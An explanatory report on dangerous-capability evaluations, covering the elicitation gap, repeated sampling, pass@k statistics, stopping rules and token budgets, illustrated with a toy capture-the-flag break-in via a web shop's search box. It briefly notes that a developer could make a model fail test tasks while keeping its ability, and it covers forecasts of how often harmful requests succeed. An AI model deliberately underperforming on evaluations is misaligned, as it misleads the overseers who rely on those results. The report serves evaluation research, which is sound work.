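# Repeated attempts and the elicitation gap in dangerous-capability evaluations

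## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and what can it miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do tasks that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run such tests on their new models, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it.

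*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that safely stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer usually goes ahead, assuming that the model would also fail at the real activity. Every test involves both a model and a setup, such as the prompts and tools, so a failure supports that assumption less if the setup was at fault.

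### From model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Model* here means only the trained network, not the software that runs it. A model cannot open a web page or run a program on its own.

The scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it instructions and runs its commands, makes that possible. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, built a series of scaffolds for an early experiment. The simplest offered two tools, a command line and the programming language Python, and later versions added file editing, web browsing and image input. In each, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. A token budget limits how much text an agent may read and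 write in one attempt. METR set it at 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

An agent is a model together with the scaffold, tools, prompt and budget that let it act on a task, and every score measures that whole combination. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) points out that published scores mix up what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do.

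### One task, from set-up to score

Capture-the-flag exercises come from security training. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable practice system, and contestants prove they have broken in by producing the flag.

Suppose an evaluator sets up two virtual machines with no internet connection. The agent works from the first, which has a command line and common security tools. The second runs a small web shop with a fault. Its search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a carefully written search brings up tables that customers should never see. One table holds the administrator's password, and the administrator's page displays the flag. The prompt gives the agent the shop's address, the goal and the format of the flag.

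An attempt starts from fresh copies of both machines. The agent lists the services running on the target, opens the shop, tries a few inputs and reads the error messages. It continues until it submits the flag, gives up or runs out of budget. A short program then compares the submitted string with the correct one and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic, lists this kind of exact matching among the fast, cheap and objective ways to grade. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness". The score doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong, so the evaluator also keeps the transcript, the complete record of commands and outputs.

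### Why two attempts can differ

A model outputs a probability for each possible next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, gives the example of a model continuing the words "The study found that". It might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Sampling turns these probabilities into text by drawing one token at random according to them, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. Two attempts from the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token.

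Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for token *i*, then at temperature *T* the software draws that token with probability

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1, the token probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. In the example, "participants" starts out 1.33 times as likely as "women"; the ratio rises to 1.78 at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 1.15 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the chance of selecting the most probable token approaches 1. Always selecting that token is called greedy decoding, which is usually what evaluators mean by a temperature of 0.

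Greedy decoding may not produce a model's best output. It picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always give the most probable sequence, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, although the sequence through B has probability 0.36. Even the most probable sequence may not solve the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that greedy decoding misses good outputs that begin with an unlikely token.

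Even at temperature 0, attempts are not identical in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks in ten runs at temperature 0, with nothing changed between runs. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Across the experiment, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these differences grew into different strategies because everything an agent writes becomes input for what it writes next.

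The temperature setting can also change the average score. The DeepSWE agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An agent built on another model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. Choosing temperature 0 may therefore lower a model's score by about a third or barely change it, and an evaluator can't know which without also testing a higher temperature.

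### Capability, propensity and the elicitation gap

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that could break into the practice shop but refuses on ethical grounds has the capability without the propensity, and the grading program gives it the same 0 as a model that has no idea where to start. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges that it has no precise way to separate the two and uses a practical definition instead, in which a capability evaluation should produce a number that the model's performance on some measure of risk will not exceed in a given deployment. This standard is demanding because it requires an upper limit, and an agent's score only records what one set-up achieved.

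Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting the model to plan, giving it tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, using a scaffold to guide the work step by step, and having groups of model instances criticise one another's answers. Further training is another technique. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance the model could reach with more elicitation.

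In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) gives three reasons for evaluators to care about performance that nobody has yet seen. First, someone may steal a model, or its developer may publish it, and anyone who then holds it can train it further. Second, even if the model is neither stolen nor published, many users will try many prompts. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do. METR had not tested the guidelines in a full evaluation and called them informed guesses, but the three reasons don't depend on the details of its procedure.

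### Three statements that a failure might support

When the agent comes back from the web shop without the flag, an evaluator could write down any of three conclusions:

- This attempt failed.
- This agent usually fails.
- No reasonable agent built on this model succeeds.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that agent *a* finds the flag in one attempt. The first statement describes the result of a single attempt, and it can be true for any *p*(*a*) below 1. The second means that *p*(*a*) is below one half. The third means that *p*(*a*) is close to zero for every reasonable agent that uses this model. A reasonable agent is, roughly, one that the people in the threat model could build. The threat model is the evaluator's description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

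An example with invented numbers shows how much the statements differ. After finding the shop, the model puts probability 0.8 on a command that starts guessing passwords at the login page and 0.2 on one that tests the search box. Guessing passwords uses up the budget without finding the flag. Testing the search box leads to the flag half the time. The other half of the time, the database returns a long table, and the scaffold, which shortens long outputs to save space, cuts the part containing the administrator's password. So *p*(*a*) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Nine attempts in ten fail, and the first two statements will very likely both be true.

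If a single token decides between the two commands, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of testing the search box from 0.2 to about 0.06. With the rest unchanged, *p*(*a*) drops to about 0.03. Under greedy decoding, the agent guesses passwords every time. A hundred attempts would then all fail (hardware noise aside), and an evaluator might take the failures for strong evidence about the model even though they all repeat the same choice.

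The evaluator now makes two repairs. The first changes the scaffold to save long outputs to a file that the agent can search, which raises the success rate of the search-box route to 0.9. The second adds a line of textbook advice to the prompt, to test every input field before guessing passwords, which raises the probability of starting with the search box to 0.7. The new agent succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The trained network has not changed, and the advice contains nothing specific to this shop. The first attempt still failed and the old agent still usually fails, but the third statement is false. The elicitation gap was at least 0.53, and it could be larger because nobody has shown that the repaired agent is the best one available.

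More ordinary faults have the same effect. METR's guidelines mention a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a wrongly set token limit that stops a run early, and a refusal that a little more training would remove. The task itself may also be faulty. Anthropic advises its engineers that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task, not an incapable agent.

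### Why the direction of the error matters

People deciding whether to release a model usually need to know whether the third statement is true. One genuine success by one reasonable agent refutes it, but failures can only make it more plausible, since there is always another agent to try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound. Even the lower bound is narrow, because breaking into one practice shop doesn't show how well an agent's skill would carry over to a company's defended network.

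To infer safety from a failure, an evaluator needs the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart set out in *Declare and Justify*. One is that the threat model covers the routes that matter. An AI model that cannot exploit a faulty search box might still write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Another is that the proxy task is necessary, so that a model that fails it could not carry out the real attack some other way. A third is that the elicitation was adequate. Repeating the attempt helps with none of the three if the agent stays the same and the fault lies in its tools.

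Concern about elicitation developed alongside the early evaluations of 2023 and 2024. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers don't know about. By the end of 2024, Barnett and Thiergart had cited a cybersecurity test on which a new scaffold multiplied an existing model's score.

The two sides come closest to direct disagreement over whether evaluators can ever satisfy the third assumption. Barnett and Thiergart hold that no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. Redwood Research sets a lower standard for human misuse, where evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the people they stand in for. In its example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing. Barnett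 and Thiergart accept that comparison in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet it, least of all against a state with its own specialists. Both sides also recognize that the comparison can become outdated, because better scaffolds keep appearing. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to repeat the evaluation as methods improve, which works while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are public or stolen, a later evaluation can still reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

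## What does one failed attempt prove, and how much do repeated attempts reveal?

An agent that finds the flag in the practice web shop nine times out of ten may still fail the one time an evaluator runs it. That one failure would not let the evaluator distinguish it from an agent that never succeeds. Running it again helps only if later attempts can turn out differently from the first.

### Repeating the same choice

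Under greedy decoding, later attempts mostly repeat the first, as with the agent that always guessed passwords, so an evaluator learns about as much from one failure as from a hundred. The evaluator can learn far more by sampling. If the model puts probability 0.6 on an approach that never works and 0.4 on one that always does, greedy decoding fails every time, but five attempts at temperature 1 have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one success.

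Greedy decoding can still give the better average score. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which models write tests for real software bugs, GPT-4's results tended to get worse and more variable as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7. A model's first choice may well be its best, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do a task at all also needs to see its second and third choices, which greedy decoding doesn't show.

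### What a run of failures rules out

Let *p* be the probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

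Any higher success rate would make the observed failures still less likely.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an agent with a 5% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

At 95% confidence, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. When all *n* attempts fail and *n* is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many attempts.

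An attacker may also make more than one attempt, which makes the bound less reassuring. If the true success rate sits exactly at the bound, the same formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in another *n* attempts. A hundred failures in the laboratory are therefore compatible with a 95% chance of success for an attacker who tries a hundred times. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with *m* attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, the evaluator needs *n* ≥ *m* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, or about 28 failed attempts for each one the attacker can make. For an attacker with ten attempts, the evaluator needs about 285.

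### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For one task and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@k) and a 0.001% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^k). Pass@k fits an attacker who can easily retry and needs to succeed only once, while pass^k fits a plan that a single failure would ruin.

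Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both quantities from a limited number of attempts. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly *k* attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result depends heavily on luck. The standard alternative comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI presented Codex, a language model further trained on public code. They made *n* = 200 attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, counted the number *c* that passed automatic tests, and calculated

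pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded attempts that contain nothing but failures.

When one of ten attempts succeeds and *k* = 5, C(9, 5) = 126 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five leave out the successful attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.1 into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 instead.

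The second figure, 0.41, would be exactly right if *p* were 0.1, but the evaluator doesn't know *p*, so the estimator has to be accurate on average over the results that chance might produce. Suppose *p* really is 0.1 and many evaluators each make ten attempts. About 35% of them see no success and report 0 by either method. Across all the evaluators, estimates from the formula of Chen and colleagues average 0.41, the true value, while the plug-in estimates average only 0.35. For a safety test, this underestimate is an error in the wrong direction, because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

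The matching estimator for pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the measure and this estimator to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that work with tools and users. Six successes in ten attempts give a pass^5 estimate of 6/252, or 2.4%. Plugging in the observed success rate, which is biased upwards for pass^k, gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

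An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one evaluation. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the pass@k estimator. If *h*(*c*) is the estimate that *c* successes would produce and P(*c*) is the probability of seeing *c* successes, then

Var = Σ *h*(*c*)² P(*c*) − (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)², summed over *c* from 0 to *n*.

With one success in ten attempts, using 0.1 for the unknown *p*, the standard error of the 0.50 estimate is about 0.33, so ten attempts give a very imprecise estimate of pass@5. With no successes, the calculation is more misleading because the estimate and its standard error are both 0. As Milletarì and Kundu note, this does not establish that the true rate is zero. Under the upper bound given earlier, *p* could still be as high as 26%, which would make pass@5 78%. An evaluator who has seen only failures should report the bound and leave out the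 standard error.

### Matching the temperature to the number of attempts

Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues give three of the problems as examples, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first, and would have an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. A hundred attempts would raise the chance on the third to 39%.

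The best temperature also changed with the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A low temperature suits a single attempt because it keeps the output close to the model's most probable answer, but more varied answers help over a hundred attempts because only one has to be right. *Code Llama* (2023) reports the same pattern for a later family of models, in which higher temperatures lowered pass@1 and raised pass@10 and pass@100.

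Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 reduced pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and suggested that very high temperatures make the output of a good enough model too varied to be correct. All these results come from short programs, so the particular temperatures may not carry over to long agent tasks, but the practical lesson probably does. An evaluator who picks the temperature with the best single-attempt score, and then makes a hundred attempts at that setting, may understate what the model can achieve in a hundred attempts.

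### Why an average score hides the answer

An agent can average 10% on single attempts at two suites of 100 tasks for different reasons. In the first suite, it has a 10% chance of solving each task. In the second, it always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other ninety. After 20 attempts at each task, the expected share of tasks solved at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, in the first suite and still 10% in the second. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the single-attempt average whether the agent could eventually solve most of the tasks or has already solved all it can.

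Real suites fall between these extremes. On the software-repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the DeepSWE agent with its own training scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, five attempts would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent must have nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

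A stable average score can also hide variation in which tasks an agent solves. *SWE-agent* (2024), which built a scaffold for repairing software with GPT-4, repeated its evaluation six times. The overall score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six runs, because it solved a somewhat different set each time.

A model's average success rate can change while its coverage, the share of tasks with at least one success, stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business settings they tested. At *k* = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at *k* = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. They think this suggests that training mostly made the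 model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. They also warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after training, so a low pass@k cannot replace a training experiment.

Evaluators usually want to say something about a whole kind of task, such as breaking into web servers, and not only about the examples they happened to test. More attempts at the same examples help less with that than they seem to. With *M* tasks drawn at random from a wider population and *n* attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

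τ²/*M* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*Mn*).

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the average chance variation within a task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which understated the error by a factor of nearly three. Even unlimited attempts at each task would have lowered the correct standard error only to about 0.071. An evaluator in that position should add tasks, and should select them at random, because extra attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

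### Power laws in repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone improved the results of the models of the time. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming, and made up to 250 full agent attempts at each software-repair task in SWE-bench Lite. An agent built on the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% in a single attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Someone who tested it with one sample per problem would almost certainly have recorded negligible ability.

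Repeated attempts were also cheap. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek agent cost about $11 for the whole set and solved 29.6% of the tasks, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o, using the same scaffold, cost $39 and solved 24.0%. These prices and models are long out of date, but they show why a low single-attempt score may not be reassuring if the people in the threat model can afford to retry.

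Attackers still have to recognise a correct answer. Software tests and hidden flags make that easy. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The usual methods of choosing one answer, such as taking the most common, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Where an attacker cannot test the results safely or cheaply, pass@k overstates how much repeated attempts would help.

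Coverage often grew along a regular curve. Brown and colleagues modelled coverage *c* after *k* samples as *c* ≈ exp(*ak*ᵇ), with constants *a* and *b* fitted to each model and task set. Both constants are negative, because *c* is below 1 and grows with *k*, so −log *c* shrinks as a power of *k*. The fit was loose in places, especially on a set of formal mathematics problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this regularity is odd, because the chance that every attempt at a single task fails is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law in the long run. They checked the prediction on 128 mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues' data and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had repeatedly tried to get AI systems to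 answer. Each problem and request showed the exponential pattern, but the averages across them generally followed power laws.

This happens because success rates vary between tasks. If a suite's success rates, *p*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(*k* + 1). So 10% remain after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a success rate of 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain after 9. Progress is slower with the even spread because the easy tasks are solved early, leaving the hard ones. After *k* attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have success rates of roughly 1/*k* or less, so further progress depends on how many tasks have very small rates.

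Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. For large *k*, −log(pass@k) shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. An even spread of success rates near zero corresponds to *b* = 1. A smaller *b* means that more tasks have success rates near zero and that −log(pass@k) falls more slowly. At *b* = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve it. This also explains why −log(pass@k) fell faster than any power law for one small model, Llama 3 8B. Every request had succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so it had no concentration of near-zero success rates to slow the decline.

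An evaluator therefore can't infer much about any one task from a smooth curve for the whole suite. The curve may keep rising because the agent is solving tasks on which it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, while its success rate on the task that matters most is one in a million.

### Forecasting successes that nobody has seen

A task with a success rate below 1/*n* will usually show no successes in *n* attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues count the tasks with no successes and fit a distribution of success rates that puts the same share of tasks below 1/*n*. From this distribution they can calculate pass@k for values of *k* larger than anyone has tried. On simulated data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

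The method has to assume a shape for the distribution of success rates that are too low to observe in *n* attempts. A smooth distribution over small positive rates implies that the agent will eventually solve every task. If some of the unsolved tasks have a true rate of zero, coverage will level off instead, and *n* attempts aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. In a possible example from Brown and colleagues' data, the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 samples per problem. That puts the upper bound on the success rate for any one problem at 0.03%, but the true rate could be 0.01% or zero.

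Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid part of the difficulty by measuring probabilities directly. If the evaluator chooses an output in advance, the model's token probabilities give the chance that it would produce that text in response to a given prompt. A single pass through the model can then reveal a one-in-a-million probability that would take millions of samples to detect by counting successes.

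Their forecast concerns many different prompts, not repeated attempts with the same one. Most prompts have almost no chance of producing the output, and the risk comes from the few most effective. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of producing the output that only one prompt in *n* matches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the line should continue beyond the data for many distributions. If it does, −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*.

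To see how the extrapolation works, suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. Applying the same factor again gives 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the best prompt in 10,000, and once more gives about 1.7% for the best in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts and one sample from each would very probably have shown nothing.

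Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Each forecast rests on ten data points, so an unlucky evaluation set can skew it. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is not the case when people learn from failed prompts and write better ones.

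The shortcut is also hard to apply to agents. Thousands of different command sequences could break into the web shop, and each depends on what the server sends back, so no single text represents success. An evaluator could estimate each starting prompt's success rate by repeated sampling, but this would again miss rates below 1/*n*.

### Deciding when to stop

AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary attempts waste compute. In August 2026 the institute released optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation whether further attempts are worthwhile. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch of attempts, the software updates a statistical model of the success rates and calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the rate with 97% probability if the statistical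 model is right. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points in the tests) or, as a fallback, when further attempts no longer narrow it.

In nine test settings, this would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts with little change in the scores. But the lowest success rate in the pass/fail tests was about 5%, and dangerous-capability evaluations often involve much rarer successes. A long run of failures narrows the interval quickly, so the software may stop just before a rare success. To guard against this, Pilditch made the software multiply the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. This forces it to collect more data.

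He tested the safeguard on simulated data with 2,000 planned attempts and a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the software continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation switched the safeguard on below a threshold of 10%, and the default is now 1%. The premature estimate of 2.7% is above 1%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop if the software compares the threshold with its fitted estimate rather than the raw share of successes.

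To keep the calculation stable, the statistical model for pass/fail scores holds each task's success rate at or above about 0.25%, so it cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. This has little effect on average scores, which the tool is mainly meant to measure.

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can succeed at all needs a different stopping rule. They can stop after one success, once they have checked that it is genuine. If every attempt fails, they can stop when the zero-success bound falls below the rate that would matter under the threat model. For a rate of 1%, that takes 299 failed attempts at the same task. This rule gives a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds, because stopping at the first success tends to overstate the rate.

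### When the formulas fail

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent. Suppose a fault in the practice shop's server disables the search box on half of all days, and on the other days the agent finds the flag half the time. Its average success rate is 25%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would all fail only 5.6% of the time. If the evaluator makes all ten on the same day, they all fail just over 50% of the time, because the fault affects every attempt that day. The zero-success bound would then put the rate below 26% with more confidence than the data justify. Reusing the same random seed or leaving files from one attempt where the next can find them causes similar problems. Fresh machines, new seeds and attempts on different days help keep attempts independent.

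Dependence can also make an agent more dangerous than the formulas suggest. A person who reads the transcript of a failed attempt may spot the mistake and change the instructions for the next one. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so pass@k calculated from independent attempts is too low. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent attempts to future work. Pilditch's method assumes that the order of the results carries no information, which is false when an agent improves from one attempt to the next.

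Very small success rates are hard to measure even when the attempts are independent. An agent that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will fail all of a hundred attempts 99.9% of the time, and lowering the upper bound on its success rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures. That many attempts is feasible for short answers, but hardly feasible for agents that work for hours on each one. At that success rate, even a grading program that wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand would produce far more false successes than real ones. And if the agent always runs out of tokens before the last step, its success rate under that token budget is zero, however often the evaluator repeats the attempt.

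## What happens when an agent gets a larger budget instead of another attempt?

An agent that needs eight million tokens to break into the practice web shop will fail every attempt capped at five million, but it could succeed in a single attempt capped at ten million.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use a given amount of computation serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts that each start from scratch. A long attempt lets the agent keep its progress and repair its mistakes. Suppose an attack consists of 32 steps in a fixed order, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right. If one mistake ends the attempt, the agent completes the attack only 3.4% of the time (0.9³²), and the chance that at least one of ten separate attempts succeeds is 29%. If the agent has enough tokens to retry each failed step once, its chance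 on each step rises to 99%, and a single attempt succeeds 72% of the time. That attempt also uses an average of only about 30 steps' worth of tokens, compared with 97 for the ten separate attempts, which keep repeating the early steps.

Separate attempts work better when an agent can't recover from an early decision. The original agent in the practice shop usually got stuck guessing passwords and found the flag 10% of the time. Ten times the budget would mostly let it guess more passwords. Ten fresh attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 65%, because each gives the agent another chance to start with the search box.

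One formula covers both cases. Let F(*t*) be the probability that an attempt has succeeded by the time it has used *t* tokens. If an evaluator divides a total budget *B* equally among *k* attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − F(*B*/*k*))ᵏ.

With a fixed total token budget, a larger *k* gives the agent more attempts but fewer tokens for each. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task in a single attempt of ten million tokens. If its chance is 20% with one million tokens, ten independent attempts of that length have an 89% chance of at least one success, which is better than the single long attempt. If its chance is only 5% with one million tokens, the ten short attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success, and the long attempt is better.

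### The capability curve

An evaluator can estimate F by recording when each long attempt first succeeds. Suppose five attempts each have a limit of ten million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.8, 3 and 7 million tokens, and two reach the limit without succeeding. The estimated success rate is 20% at one million tokens, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the term "capability curve" for a plot of these rates across a whole set of tasks.

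The two attempts that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more than 12 million, so 60% is a lower bound on the agent's success rate with a larger budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, later successes are likely. A flat curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because something other than the model may have stopped progress, such as a timeout, a cap on the number of commands or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work.

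To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, look at the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*t*) is the success rate at *t* tokens and *L* is the limit, they calculate

*g* = (*y*(*L*) − *y*(*L*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak when *g* is below 1. A curve that climbs from 58% at five million tokens to 60% at ten million has a *g* of 6.6.

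These curves cannot fall, because they record only the first success. A model that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still gets full credit. Reading the one-million-token score off a ten-million-token attempt assumes the agent would work the same way under the smaller limit.

### The same method on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, all researchers at AISI, compared six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Every model used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. The models attempted 86 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro and 12 advanced mathematics problems from FrontierMath. They also responded, without tools, to 100 medical conversations from HealthBench Hard and 100 expert questions on many subjects from Humanity's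 Last Exam.

The limits ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. These totals count everything a model reads and writes, and much of that is rereading, because a scaffold normally sends the running text again before each command. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a turn. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. This is called context compaction.

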